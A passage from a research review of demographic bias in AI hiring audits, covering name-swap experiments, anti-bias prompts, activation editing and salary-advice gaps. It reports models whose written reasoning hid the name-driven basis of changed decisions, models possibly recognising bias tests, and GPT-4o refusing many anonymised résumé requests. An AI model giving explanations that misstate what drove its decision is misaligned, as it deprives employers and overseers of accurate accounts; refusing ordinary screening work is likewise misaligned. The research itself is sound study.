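Two later audits include newer models. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested Kimi K3, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra and Qwen3.5-397B, which was also in Gao and colleagues' panel. They put 40 names associated with Black, White, Hispanic and Asian men and women on each of 12 résumés, and asked the models for a rating in one test and a yes-or-no decision in another.

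Across the five models, the callback gap (White minus Black) was 0.2 points, with a 95% interval from −0.2 to +0.5. This rules out an average preference for Black-coded names as large as those Gao and colleagues found in most later models. The interval is narrow for so few résumés, probably because nearly every résumé was a clear yes or no for a given model, whatever the name. A set with more borderline applicants might have shown a larger gap.

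Black-named applicants scored 0.047 points higher than White-named ones on a five-point scale, but the difference was not significant after correction for the 36 comparisons planned across hiring, lending and medical triage. When the researchers switched on reasoning for two models in a small follow-up, the advantage for Black-named applicants fell from 0.075 points to 0.009. This suggests that results obtained without reasoning may overstate the gap in models that use it, though two models are too few to confirm this.

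A model might also favour Black-coded names because it recognises a test of racial bias. Vohra and Ravikiran showed the models the requests they had received earlier and asked what each was for. When answering in their own words, the models never described a request with a single application as a bias test. They did so more often when "a test of fairness" was a listed answer, but they also chose that answer for most of the control requests that contained no racial comparison. Recognition is therefore unlikely to explain the gaps in single applications, at least in these models.

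The same paper shows how poor matching can create the appearance of bias. In one extra run, Black-named applicants appeared to score 0.32 points lower than White-named ones. The researchers traced this to a scheduling mistake that had put Black names on weaker résumés more often. When they gave every résumé an equal mix of names, the difference almost disappeared.

Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested four models whose weights anyone can download, using résumés for 14 jobs in India. In one experiment, the résumés carried 400 first names associated with White, Black, Hispanic, Asian and South Asian people, and the models scored each résumé from 0 to 100. Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Ultra showed 29 significant differences between groups defined by ethnicity and gender. For the same orthopaedic surgeon's résumé, its median score was 78 with Hispanic men's names and 85 with South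 Asian women's names. MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-oss-120b showed no significant differences. The paper does not report whether Nemotron favoured Black or White names, so it can't confirm or contradict a change in the direction of bias between those groups. It does show that models still differ greatly.

A second experiment compared surnames from India's Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, groups with constitutional protection, with other Indian surnames. Roy and colleagues found no significant overall difference in any model, but individual scores varied widely. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave a surgeon's résumé 30 under Rahul Damor, a name from the protected groups, and 70 under Rahul Tiwari. Nemotron favoured the protected-group name on a lawyer's résumé, giving it 78 under Sneha Yadav and 55 under Sneha Jha. The researchers chose these examples after seeing the results, so they may reflect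 chance, but either gap could decide whether a real applicant got an interview.

Neither audit covers GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1, which OpenAI and Anthropic released in September 2026, and there appears to be no public hiring audit of either model. The developers' own reports don't include one. The model-safety section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers subjects such as harmful requests, teenage users and images, but not hiring. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports results on a test of demographic bias, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering. One question describes a 78-year-old and a 22-year-old at a book club and asks which was forgetful, without giving any evidence. The model correctly answered "unknown" to every question of this type. A model that screens résumés usually doesn't have that option, because the employer asks for a yes, a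 no or a score.

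## Hiring prompts with realistic company details

Gao and colleagues used short profiles and a few facts about each vacancy, and found mostly small gaps in favour of Black-coded names in models from 2024 onwards. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) used full résumés and several hundred words about the employer. It found average gaps of up to 12 points in the same direction, even though every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate.

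### Two earlier tests with short prompts

An anti-bias prompt is an instruction telling the model not to let demographic characteristics affect its decision. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) tested several on Anthropic's Claude 2.0. They had a language model write 70 yes-or-no questions about loans, visas, job offers and other decisions, each with a paragraph about the person. Filling in every combination of nine ages, three genders and five racial groups produced 9,450 prompts. In a second version, a name indicated race and gender.

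The researchers recorded the probability p that the model would answer yes and converted it to log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). A group's discrimination score is the difference between its log odds and those of a 60-year-old White man. If the man's chance of a yes is 50%, a score of 1 means the other person's chance is 73%. Without an anti-bias prompt, Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and people who were not White, and disfavoured people over 60.

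Two anti-bias prompts worked especially well. One told the model that discrimination was illegal, and the other also asked it to imagine a profile with the protected characteristics removed. With either prompt, the average score fell to about 0.15, which would turn a 50% chance into about 54%. The decisions still correlated at about 0.92 with the original ones. This check was necessary because a model that gave everyone the same answer would score zero.

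*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) excluded five of the 70 scenarios for flaws. In two of the five, a yes was bad for the person, as in a question about suspending someone's account. Human raters had seen only 29 of the 70 scenarios.

Veldanda, Grob and colleagues (2023), in *Are Emily and Greg Still More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, used real résumés instead of paragraphs. They put Black and White men's and women's names on 334 résumés from IT, teaching and construction, and asked GPT-3.5, Google's Bard and Claude whether each résumé suited a given job category. Among résumés that belonged to the category, they found no significant difference by race or gender.

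Karvonen and Marks cite both studies as evidence that anti-bias prompts remove racial and gender bias in simple tests. This is inaccurate for the second study, because Veldanda and colleagues found no racial or gender gap to remove. The abstract of the workshop version that Karvonen and Marks cite, *Investigating Hiring Bias in Large Language Models*, also describes the models as robust across race and gender. Veldanda and colleagues tested an equal-opportunity statement only in an appendix, on Bard and Claude, and its effect depended on the trait. Among suitable IT résumés, the statement reduced Claude's gap between candidates who did and did not mention a pregnancy from 28 points to 2, but the gap between Democrats and Republicans stayed at almost 50.

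The first study showed anti-bias prompts working mainly where the text stated a person's race. When only a name indicated race, Claude 2.0's preference for Black people over White people was not statistically significant even without such a prompt. So neither study shows an anti-bias prompt removing a gap between Black and White names, which is what Karvonen and Marks later measured.

### Adding Meta to the prompt

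Karvonen and Marks took 111 IT résumés from the collection that Veldanda and colleagues had used and varied the names and pronouns. They told each model to act as a screening agent and answer yes or no to interviewing each candidate. They ran four anti-bias prompts separately and averaged the results. The prompts were a brief legal reminder, a warning against discrimination in either direction taken from Tamkin and colleagues, an instruction to check for hidden assumptions, and a long statement about equal opportunity.

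The realistic version of the prompt named Meta as the employer, gave three locations on the US West Coast and added the culture text from the company's careers page. The figures below are averages of each model's four results in the paper's tables. The gap is White minus Black, so a negative number means the model favoured Black-named candidates.

| Model | Accepted, short prompt | Racial gap, points | Accepted, Meta prompt | Racial gap, points |
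|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 87% | −1.9 | 40% | −11.6 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 86% | +0.7 | 53% | −10.3 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 93% | −0.5 | 83% | −3.8 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 95% | −0.5 | 80% | −2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 84% | −1.1 | 68% | −8.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80% | −0.5 | 49% | −8.4 |
| GPT-4o | 75% | −1.1 | 59% | −6.6 |

The paper reports that the gap for Mistral Small went from 2% to 11%. With the legal reminder, for example, the model accepted 98 of 222 applications with Black names and 66 of 222 with White names. For the three commercial models at the bottom of the table, which were among the leading models of early 2025, the gap went from about 1 point or less to between 6 and 9 points.

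All seven models also favoured women in the Meta version, in most cases by a smaller margin. GPT-4o already favoured women by 3.8 points with the short prompt, so the finding that short prompts showed almost no bias is more accurate for race than for gender.

None of the four anti-bias prompts was reliably the best. Mistral's racial gap was 4 points with the warning from Tamkin and colleagues and 13 to 15 points with the other three prompts. Gemini's gap was 11 points with the same warning, twice as large as with the request to check for hidden assumptions. Karvonen and Marks used an anti-bias prompt in every test, so their results show that these prompts did not prevent a large gap, but not whether any of them helped.

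Meta's text praises varied backgrounds, which might have encouraged the models to favour Black candidates and women. Karvonen and Marks therefore deleted the section on accessibility and engagement and ran the three commercial models again. The gaps remained about the same size. The shortened text still contained "Serve everyone" and "Give people a voice", but these phrases seem too mild to explain the gaps. Karvonen and Marks also found gaps in the same direction with text from General Motors and the software company Palantir, although both texts mention diverse views or backgrounds.

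### Written reasoning and the top-10% rule

Karvonen and Marks next asked the commercial models to give one or two sentences of reasoning before answering. They report that this removed the racial gap in the Meta version of the prompt, but in their tables the gap clearly disappears only for Gemini, falling from 8.4 points to 0.1. GPT-4o's gap fell from 6.6 points to almost 4.

The Claude results don't show whether reasoning affects the gap, because the researchers changed models. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected nearly everyone under the stricter rule tested next, so they used the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They mention the substitution only for that stricter condition, but the paper's tables also list the older model for the earlier reasoning test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a gap of 2.4 points in that test, and there is no result for it without reasoning.

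The stricter rule stated that the job had more than 200 applicants for 10 interviews and that the models should accept only candidates in roughly the top 10% of IT professionals. The models still wrote out their reasoning, but the gap in favour of Black-named candidates rose to 7.8 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 7.4 for Gemini. GPT-4o's gap rose only to 4.6 points, but it now accepted so few people that a gap of a few points was proportionally much larger. With one anti-bias prompt, it accepted applications with Black names at twice the rate of those with White names (28 of 222 compared with 14 of 222).

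### Company details or a higher bar

Karvonen discussed possible causes with readers of *Race and Gender Bias as an Example of Unfaithful Chain of Thought in the Wild*, a LessWrong forum post about the paper. One reader suggested that a model imitates the screening it associates with a company like Meta, while a generic prompt leaves its usual neutral behavior unchanged. Karvonen found this plausible but had no strong guess about why the top-10% rule often increased the gap as well.

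Differences in acceptance rates may partly explain the differences in gaps. A model that accepts most candidates, like GPT-3.5-turbo in the earlier comparison, has few close decisions for a name to change. The Meta text lowered every model's acceptance rate, and the two models whose rates stayed highest, Gemma-2 27B and Gemma-3 27B, had the smallest gaps. Gemini shows the same pattern across conditions. It accepted 49% of candidates in the Meta version, with a gap of 8.4 points. Asking for reasoning raised its acceptance rate to 87% and the gap disappeared. The top-10% rule then lowered the rate to 47% and the gap returned.

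This can't be the whole explanation. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted 82% of candidates in the Meta version with one of the anti-bias prompts and still had a gap of 7.5 points, while GPT-4o accepted 75% with the short prompt and had a gap of about 1 point. Gao and colleagues also found small gaps in models that accepted about half of their applicants. Their prompts named the employer and the location, so the company's name alone is unlikely to be the cause. The culture text or the longer résumés may matter more, but Karvonen and Marks added the name, locations and culture text together, so their experiment can't separate their effects.

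### Sixty-three résumés and no mention of race

Karvonen and Marks checked more than 1,000 responses from conditions with a significant gap, using keyword searches and GPT-4o as a reader, and found none that mentioned race or gender as a reason. If the responses had mentioned either one, an employer could have caught the problem by reading them.

They looked most closely at Claude Sonnet 4, using the longer reasoning it was trained to produce. They loosened the rule to 20 interviews for more than 200 applicants to get enough acceptances, and the model then accepted 39%. It favoured Black candidates and women by 10 to 11 points. Its decision on 63 résumés changed with the name and pronouns, but its reasoning in those cases never mentioned race or gender.

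One of the 63 describes an IT specialist with a military background and about 20 years of experience. When the candidate was named Tamika Williams, the model recommended an interview, citing the long experience, engineering degree and leadership. For Todd Baker, it listed much the same strengths but rejected the candidate, citing an outdated résumé format and a lack of experience at modern technology companies. Its response for Williams raised similar concerns but gave them less weight.

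Some of the 63 changed decisions must have gone against Black candidates or women. The changes came from more than half of the résumés, so if they had all favoured these groups, the overall gaps would have been far larger than 10 or 11 points. Some changes may also have been random, in which case there was no demographic reason to report. The paper doesn't say how many went in each direction. Even so, the explanations gave no sign of a preference that was clear in the totals. The same problem affects models judging texts labelled with different authors.

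Karvonen suggests in the post that screening a résumé is easy enough for a model to decide without writing out its reasoning. Its explanation can then justify a choice it has already made. Written reasoning might reveal more in tasks that a model can't complete without it.

### Colleges instead of names

Deleting names is a common way to make screening fairer. To test the limits of this approach, Karvonen and Marks removed the name and email address from each résumé and added a line saying the candidate belonged to a college's alumni technology network. The college was either historically Black (Howard in Washington or Morehouse in Atlanta) or mostly White (Georgetown in Washington or Emory in Atlanta).

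In the Meta version, all four open models favoured the candidates from Howard and Morehouse. The gap averaged 7.6 points for both Mistral Small and Gemma-3 12B, and between 2 and 3 points for the other two.

A college also suggests prestige and a type of education, so the gap may not be due to race. *Beyond the Name* (2026), which examines résumés without names in an Australian setting, cautions that being able to recover a candidate's ethnicity doesn't prove that it affects hiring. The colleges did change the models' decisions, and the best evidence that race was the reason is that neutralising the models' representations of race through activation editing removed most of the gap.

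Models can pick up clues less obvious than the college a candidate attended. In *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), 18 models inferred ethnicity and gender from subtle cultural markers in anonymised résumés from Singapore. Asking the models for a rationale did not reliably reduce the bias.

### Editing what the model represents

Each layer of a language model turns every word or word fragment in the text into a long list of numbers called an activation. An activation is a vector, like those in the ranking test, and differences in race or gender tend to shift it in a consistent direction. Activation editing changes these numbers while the model runs, here to neutralise what they represent about race or gender. Employers and researchers can do this only with models whose internals they can access, so Karvonen and Marks edited only the four open models, not the commercial ones.

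To find the direction for race, they ran the scenarios from Tamkin and colleagues through each model and averaged the activations for White and Black people separately. Call the two averages at a given layer r_W and r_B. The next step divides each number in their difference by σ, the standard deviation of that number across activations, so that numbers that vary widely for other reasons don't dominate. This is the whitening step, and ε is a tiny constant (0.0001) that prevents division by zero:

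d = (r_W − r_B) / (σ + ε)

Dividing d by its own length gives u, an arrow of length 1. The dot product of an activation with u measures how far the activation lies towards the White or the Black average. The target b is the midpoint between the two groups:

b = (r_W · u + r_B · u) / 2

The edit then moves any new activation v along u until it reaches the midpoint:

v′ = v − (v · u − b) u

Suppose an activation had only two numbers. Let the White average be (7, 5), the Black average (1, 1) and the standard deviations 2 and 1. The difference between the averages is (6, 4). Whitening divides this by the standard deviations, which gives (3, 4) if we ignore ε. Dividing that by its length, 5, gives u = (0.6, 0.8). The White average scores 0.6 × 7 + 0.8 × 5 = 8.2 along u and the Black average scores 1.4, so the midpoint is 4.8.

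If a résumé produces the activation (6, 3), its score along u is 6.0, which is 1.2 above the midpoint of 4.8. The edit subtracts 1.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.72, 0.96), leaving (5.28, 2.04), which scores exactly 4.8. An activation of (2, 2) scores 2.8, so the edit moves it up to (3.2, 3.6), which also scores 4.8. The two results still differ because the edit changes only the component along u. This preserves information about experience and skills, but also any information about race that lies in other directions.

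A simpler method sets the score to zero instead of the midpoint, which in the example would move the first activation by 6.0 instead of 1.2. When Karvonen and Marks tried it, the Gemma-3 models stopped giving valid answers. Their final method makes the midpoint edit for race and gender together, at every layer and for every word or word fragment.

The next table gives the average gaps in the Meta version before and after editing, using the same sign convention as earlier (men minus women for gender). The last column is the change in score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

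| Model | Racial gap | Gender gap | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | −11.6 to +0.6 | −6.8 to −2.4 | 79.92% to 79.82% |
| Gemma-2 27B | −2.1 to +0.5 | −0.3 to +0.5 | 75.67% to 75.19% |
| Gemma-3 27B | −3.8 to −0.5 | −2.0 to −1.1 | 77.29% to 76.18% |
| Gemma-3 12B | −10.3 to −0.2 | −2.6 to −0.7 | 73.19% to 69.48% |

The edit also worked in a version with General Motors and the top-10% rule, where it cut racial gaps of 2 to 6 points to less than 1. In the college test it left gaps of about 2 points or less, although Gemma-3 12B slightly favoured Georgetown and Emory after the edit. These results are encouraging because the directions came from short invented scenarios that did not resemble the résumés. Nguyen and Tan (2025), whom Karvonen and Marks cite, had tried a related method on two smaller models. It only halved racial bias and worked poorly when the prompt changed.

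The remaining bias, which Karvonen and Marks describe as always below 2.5%, is averaged across the four anti-bias prompts. With one of them, the edited Gemma-3 12B still favoured women by 5.4 points, and with another it favoured men by 3.2, so its average of 0.7 is small partly because gaps in opposite directions cancel out.

The edit also changed how many people the models accepted. Mistral's acceptance rate for Black-named candidates fell from about 46% to 33%, close to the rate for White-named candidates, which hardly moved. Gemma-3 12B's overall rate rose by 13.5 points to 67%, and both groups ended up well above the 59% that Black-named candidates had before the edit. Karvonen and Marks attribute changes like these mainly to the correction of bias, but closing the gap doesn't require raising both groups' rates. An employer would have to check whether the edited model still picks the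 right people, because neither MMLU nor the size of the gap measures that.

Other work gives reasons for caution about the method. *Fair on the Surface?* (2026) tested similar edits in models that recommend items to users. The edits made the models less sensitive internally to demographic traits, but the differences between their recommendations did not shrink by a matching amount. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) warns that reducing one bias can make others worse. Karvonen and Marks measured only race and gender bias, so they would have missed a side effect on age or disability bias. They also did not compare editing with further training of the model, though Karvonen agreed in the post that this would be a good test.

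### Later tests of the result

The experiment covers Black and White candidates, men and women, and a single occupation. It does not examine other ethnic groups, non-binary people or combinations of race and gender. The prompts also omit a full description of the job's duties and requirements, which nearly every real vacancy has. Karvonen explained that the résumés varied so much in skill and experience that most would have been a poor match for any specific job. Real screening depends heavily on that match, so the prompts are still far from an employer's, though more realistic than the earlier ones.

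The closest replication found gaps in the same direction, but smaller ones. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven models, four of them from the original experiment, on the résumés from Karvonen and Marks. They had a language model propose features that might affect a decision, then compared the seven models' answers with each feature present and absent. The racial and gender gaps they reported all favoured Black candidates and women, by about 3 to 5 points.

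Arcuschin and colleagues' findings on written reasoning are less consistent with the original study. They were looking for biases that models don't mention, so they discarded a feature if the models cited it in more than 30% of the relevant responses. This ruled out many versions of race and gender, whereas Karvonen and Marks had found no mentions. The definitions explain some of the difference, since the newer study counted a statement that race was "not a factor" as a mention. Some of its edits also added explicit wording such as "male Director", which is easier to comment on than a name.

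Two other studies did not find substantial gaps. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) gave models 111 résumés for an IT job, in a hiring task based on Karvonen and Marks, and found no significant differences in hiring rates between demographic groups. *Minimal But Conditional* (2026) tested three current models with weaker candidates, more casual prompts and language about cultural fit, all meant to provoke bias. The effects of race and gender stayed very small, even though a separate check confirmed that the models could distinguish stronger candidates from weaker ones.

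The second result is hard to reconcile with the idea that any realistic company text produces a large gap. Newer models may be less susceptible, or Meta's text combined with these résumés may have had an unusually strong effect. Running the original prompts unchanged on current models would help decide between these explanations.

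## Salary estimates, job suggestions and written recommendations

Most of the experiments so far asked a model whether to interview an applicant, or for a score that could be used to decide. Employers also set pay, suggest other jobs and write notes for colleagues, and a model that favours women in one of these tasks can favour men in another. Among the chat models Gao and colleagues tested, most of those from 2024 onwards recommended calling women back slightly more often than men. All five models in the résumé experiment by Keita and colleagues estimated higher salaries for men.

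### Higher salary estimates for men

Keita and colleagues made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one male and one female for each of six groups: White, Black, Hispanic, Asian, Arab and Native American. Each model read every version in two roles. One was a regular recruiter who often relies on intuition under time pressure and has no training in avoiding bias. The other was a senior HR expert who has fairness training and uses standard frameworks. In separate requests, the model estimated a salary, listed ten suitable jobs and wrote a recommendation of up to three sentences.

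The table shows how much higher the average estimate was for the male versions than for the female versions, in dollars and as a percentage of the female average.

| Model | Regular recruiter | Senior HR expert |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | $1,130 (1.4%) | $829 (1.0%) |
| GPT-4o-mini | $899 (1.2%) | $756 (1.0%) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | $1,924 (2.3%) | $1,763 (2.0%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | $2,082 (2.2%) | $2,715 (2.8%) |
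| Mistral 7B | $2,088 (2.1%) | $2,301 (2.6%) |

The gap favoured men in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98% to 2.82%, and in every racial group within them. It also favoured men in 48 variants of the analysis, such as capping the highest salaries or trimming extreme values. Mentioning fairness training in the role description made little difference. Only GPT-3.5-turbo's gap changed significantly between the two roles, shrinking by about $320.

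Results from these models are weak evidence about current ones. GPT-3.5-turbo is retired, and GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral 7B are small. DeepSeek-V3, the only large model with open weights among them, dates from 2024.

### Separating the name from the wording

Besides the name, honorific (Mr., Mrs. or Ms.) and pronouns, the male and female versions differed in their opening adjective, leadership phrase and sentence of praise from colleagues. The researchers chose this wording to match stereotypes, so women were described as "caring" or "supportive" and men as "decisive" or "strong".

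One experiment tested how names and gender-coded wording each affected the salary estimates, using the Black and White versions of 300 of the résumés. Each résumé appeared with a woman's name and a man's name, and each name was paired with both female-coded and male-coded wording, making four forms.

Suppose a model's estimates for one résumé are as follows:

| | Female-coded wording | Male-coded wording |
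|---|---|---|
| Woman's name, honorific and pronouns | $80,000 | $81,000 |
| Man's name, honorific and pronouns | $81,200 | $82,400 |

Changing only the name, honorific and pronouns adds $1,200 in the left column and $1,400 in the right, an average of $1,300. Changing only the wording adds $1,000 in the top row and $1,200 in the bottom, an average of $1,100. The two averages add up to $2,400, the difference between the original male and female versions, so the name, honorific and pronouns account for 1,300 / 2,400, or 54%, of the gap.

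The table below shows the real results as percentages of the average estimate for the original female versions. An asterisk marks a significant effect of the name, honorific and pronouns. Wording had a significant effect in every row.

| Model and role | Name, honorific and pronouns | Wording | Total gap | Share from name, honorific and pronouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, recruiter | −0.41% | +1.03% | +0.62% | none detected |
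| DeepSeek, recruiter | +1.47%* | +1.03% | +2.50% | 59% |
| Llama, recruiter | +1.33%* | +2.34% | +3.67% | 36% |
| Mistral, recruiter | +1.19%* | +2.48% | +3.67% | 32% |
| GPT-4o-mini, senior expert | −0.19% | +1.49% | +1.29% | none detected |
| DeepSeek, senior expert | +0.45% | +1.51% | +1.96% | not significant |
| Llama, senior expert | +1.99%* | +1.68% | +3.67% | 54% |
| Mistral, senior expert | +0.47% | +2.85% | +3.32% | not significant |

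Where the name, honorific and pronouns had a clear effect, the wording accounted for 41% to 68% of the gap, and they accounted for the rest. These shares are rough. The total gaps for Llama and Mistral as recruiters were well above those in the main experiment, perhaps because the sample was smaller and the researchers accessed some models through different services.

Part of the wording's effect reflects job seniority rather than gender bias. Only the male versions could include "senior manager" or "board committee chair", and only the female ones "team lead" or "people manager". It is reasonable to expect a senior manager to earn more than a team lead. The name, honorific and pronouns are a cleaner test of gender, and they raised men's estimates in four of the eight cases. GPT-4o-mini was not one of the four, so the $899 difference at the start of this report probably came from the wording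 and not from the name Ryan Allen.

Keita and colleagues cite research in which human referees described women in warmer terms and men in more assertive ones. A model that favors assertive wording would therefore tend to favor men, even if it were given no names.

### Job lists and recommendations

Chance may explain most of the large difference between the job lists for men and women. Keita and colleagues measured overlap by dividing the number of titles on both lists by the number on either, so two lists of five that share two titles score 2/8, or 0.25. For the recruiter role, the average overlap of the top five titles ranged from 0.13 for Mistral to 0.37 for GPT-4o-mini. But in a small check on eight other résumés, GPT-4o-mini's lists for men and women overlapped by 0.53, about as much as its repeated answers to the same prompt (0.52).

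The first job suggested was managerial slightly more often for men in all ten combinations, by 0.5 to 2.0 percentage points, and the difference was significant in eight. The crossed experiment did not cover job lists, so the leadership phrases could explain this difference too.

In the written recommendations, the researchers counted adjectives that a standard dictionary links to warmth or to agency, meaning assertiveness. The share of warm adjectives was 0.8 to 2.3 percentage points higher for women, and the share of agency adjectives was 0.3 to 2.1 points higher for men. About two thirds of the agency adjectives were "strong", which the researchers had put only into men's profiles. When they removed the words they had inserted into men's and women's profiles from both recommendations, the differences mostly shrank to a third or less, though with DeepSeek as recruiter, 70% of the difference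 in warmth remained.

The crossed experiment gave similar results. One of 16 tests found that the name, honorific and pronouns significantly changed the share of warm or agency adjectives, and in that test men received fewer agency words. The models mostly repeated the descriptions they received. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026), models wrote German résumés for male and female names, and the counts of agency and warmth words did not differ broadly by gender.

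### Weaker results for race

Racial differences in salary varied by model. Each model had 30 tests, one for every pair of groups within each gender. In the recruiter role, 19 were significant for GPT-3.5-turbo, 17 for GPT-4o-mini, 16 for DeepSeek, five for Mistral and none for Llama.

Asian versions ranked highest on average, and White and Native American versions lowest. Models failed to identify the last two groups most often, so the ranking may partly reflect how clearly a résumé signalled any minority background. The added clauses also contained professional information. The Black version mentioned the National Society of Black Engineers, the Asian version mentioned more than one language, and the White version mentioned an alumni network. A higher salary for the Asian version could therefore reflect language skills rather than race.

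### Rated higher, offered less

*Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) used résumés from the same public collection but changed only the names and pronouns. The paper grew out of a 2024 master's thesis. Its seven models date from 2023 and early 2024 and include GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro and three versions of Meta's LLaMA 2.

The researchers gave each model 120 résumés, five from each of 24 fields. In separate requests, they asked it to rate the candidate's qualifications from 1 to 10, say whether it would hire them, and state the total annual pay it would offer. One set of tests signalled gender with common male or female first names, and the other with pronouns following a gender-neutral name such as Jordan.

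On average, the models rated women as more qualified and hired them more often, by about 14%, but offered them lower pay. GPT-4 and Gemini were exceptions on pay. Because each request was independent, the lower offers were not a response to the higher ratings.

The hiring half of this result is less solid than the other. With gendered names and the plain prompt, the hiring difference was significant in only two of six models, GPT-3.5 and the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA 2. After the researchers added a sentence about upholding diversity, equity and inclusion, it was significant in five. The sentence was meant to reduce bias, but it seems to have produced much of the preference for women. Asking the models for reasons did not reliably reduce bias either, and it made them 15% to 40% less likely to hire anyone.

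The paper's most striking pay figure, 89 cents offered to a woman for each dollar offered to a man, comes from one model (Mistral), one field (consulting) and one version of the prompt. With more than a thousand such combinations and only five résumés in each field, some large gaps will appear by chance. Across all fields the gap was under 3 cents, close to the result from Keita and colleagues, whose percentages work out to 97 to 99 cents on the dollar.

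One plausible explanation is that hiring questions resemble the cases in which developers train models to be fair, while pay questions lead models to predict what such a person earns. Neither team tested this.

### Pay advice from newer models

*AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (Born, Curhan and Bowles, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash with 80,000 requests for advice on negotiating a job offer. The candidates had identical qualifications, and only first names and pronouns indicated gender.

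All four models gave men higher salary targets than women. The difference ranged from $1,594 for Llama to $15,915 for Claude. Two of them, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had shown no clear gender gap in the callback test by Gao and colleagues. A model can therefore pass an audit of interview decisions and still give men and women different salary advice.

The models also ranked 25 terms that a candidate might negotiate. The odds of a higher ranking for remote or hybrid work were 2.3 times as great for women as for men, and the ratio for parental leave was almost the same. The models ranked stock options and help with relocation higher for men. The differences correlated closely (−0.71) with 500 US adults' ratings of how far each term belonged to the role of caregiver or breadwinner. Some women may want this advice, but the prompts mentioned neither children nor preferences. The experiment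 did not test whether people follow such advice.

*Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025) compared bias in language models' pay advice with bias in other tasks. According to Keita and colleagues, the models tested showed the most bias when they suggested a salary to ask for, and almost none when they answered benchmark questions.

### Japanese names and résumés

*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the preference for women extends beyond English and American names. It used 60 résumés in the standard Japanese format and 12 pairs of male and female first names, such as Haruto and Honoka, all with the surname Sato. Five models, prompted in Japanese, scored each candidate from 1 to 10 for jobs in finance and healthcare.

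Women scored 0.162 points higher on average, equivalent to one extra point for about one woman in six. The gap was largest for GPT-4o, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, and was not significant for Llama 3.3 70B. Women also scored higher on fit with Japanese workplace culture, although men hold nearly 90% of management posts in Japan. Claude had converted the résumés from American ones, so the setting was only partly Japanese.

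Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash thus favoured women when they scored Japanese résumés and men when they gave American pay advice. The two tests differed in language, names and jobs as well as task. Hoffstedde and colleagues did not ask about pay, so their study can't show whether higher ratings for women come with lower offers in Japan.

Telling the models to disregard names and gender had no significant effect overall. Deleting the names removed almost the entire gap, but this was inevitable because the two versions of each résumé were then identical. Real résumés contain clues besides names. GPT-4o also refused 42% of the requests in which a placeholder replaced the name.

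### The wording of the job advertisement

The tests above varied only the candidate, but *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026) also varied the job advertisement. Six small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, rated from 1 to 10 how strongly they would recommend a job to a candidate. The prompt described the candidate only with a label such as "Female" or "Black or African American", without a name or résumé.

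Twenty advertisements used agentic words such as "competitive" and "decisive", and twenty used communal ones such as "supportive". Women's average score was 6.72 for the agentic advertisements and 7.53 for the communal ones. Men's scores, 6.85 and 7.11, did not differ significantly. Women scored only 0.13 points below men for the agentic jobs and 0.42 above them for the communal ones, though Kitahara and Yamaguchi describe the result as a penalty for women. When the models played a job seeker and rated their own interest, the effect on women disappeared.

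The test for race used 20 pairs of advertisements with the same job title but different descriptions. One advertisement in each pair welcomed underrepresented candidates, and the other asked for things like "seamless cultural fit" and a polished style.

| Candidate | Inclusive advertisement | "Cultural fit" advertisement | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 8.45 | 6.25 | −2.20 |
| Hispanic | 8.38 | 6.41 | −1.97 |
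| Asian | 8.26 | 6.69 | −1.57 |
| White | 7.16 | 6.16 | −1.00 |

Black candidates lost the most, but their average for the "cultural fit" jobs was still slightly above that of White candidates. On average, the coded language removed an advantage without creating a disadvantage. Mistral was the exception, scoring non-White candidates 1.27 points below White ones for these jobs.

These effects are probably larger than they would be with full résumés, because the model has no information except race. They still show that an employer's own text can change which group a model favours.

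## Order, length and other known biases of models used as judges

The experiments described so far changed something about an applicant or an employer. Most of the evidence on how the order and length of texts affect models' judgements comes from models that grade chatbots' answers. This evidence is relevant to hiring because the same models also assess applicants, and a name may be one more irrelevant cue that influences them.

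### Why developers use models as judges

Open-ended tasks, such as writing a travel blog about Hawaii, have no answer key. Developers can pay people to judge which of two chatbots wrote the better blog, but this is slow and expensive. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) tested whether GPT-4 and other models could do the judging instead. They wrote 80 two-part questions, known as MT-Bench, and collected about 3,000 votes on chatbots' answers from 58 people, mostly graduate students.

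Their prompt for pairwise choice gives the question, then two answers labelled Assistant A and Assistant B. It tells the judge to be impartial and to consider qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth. The judge writes a short explanation and ends with A, B or a tie. Much like an anti-bias prompt, it also tells the judge to ignore the order of the answers, their length and the assistants' names.

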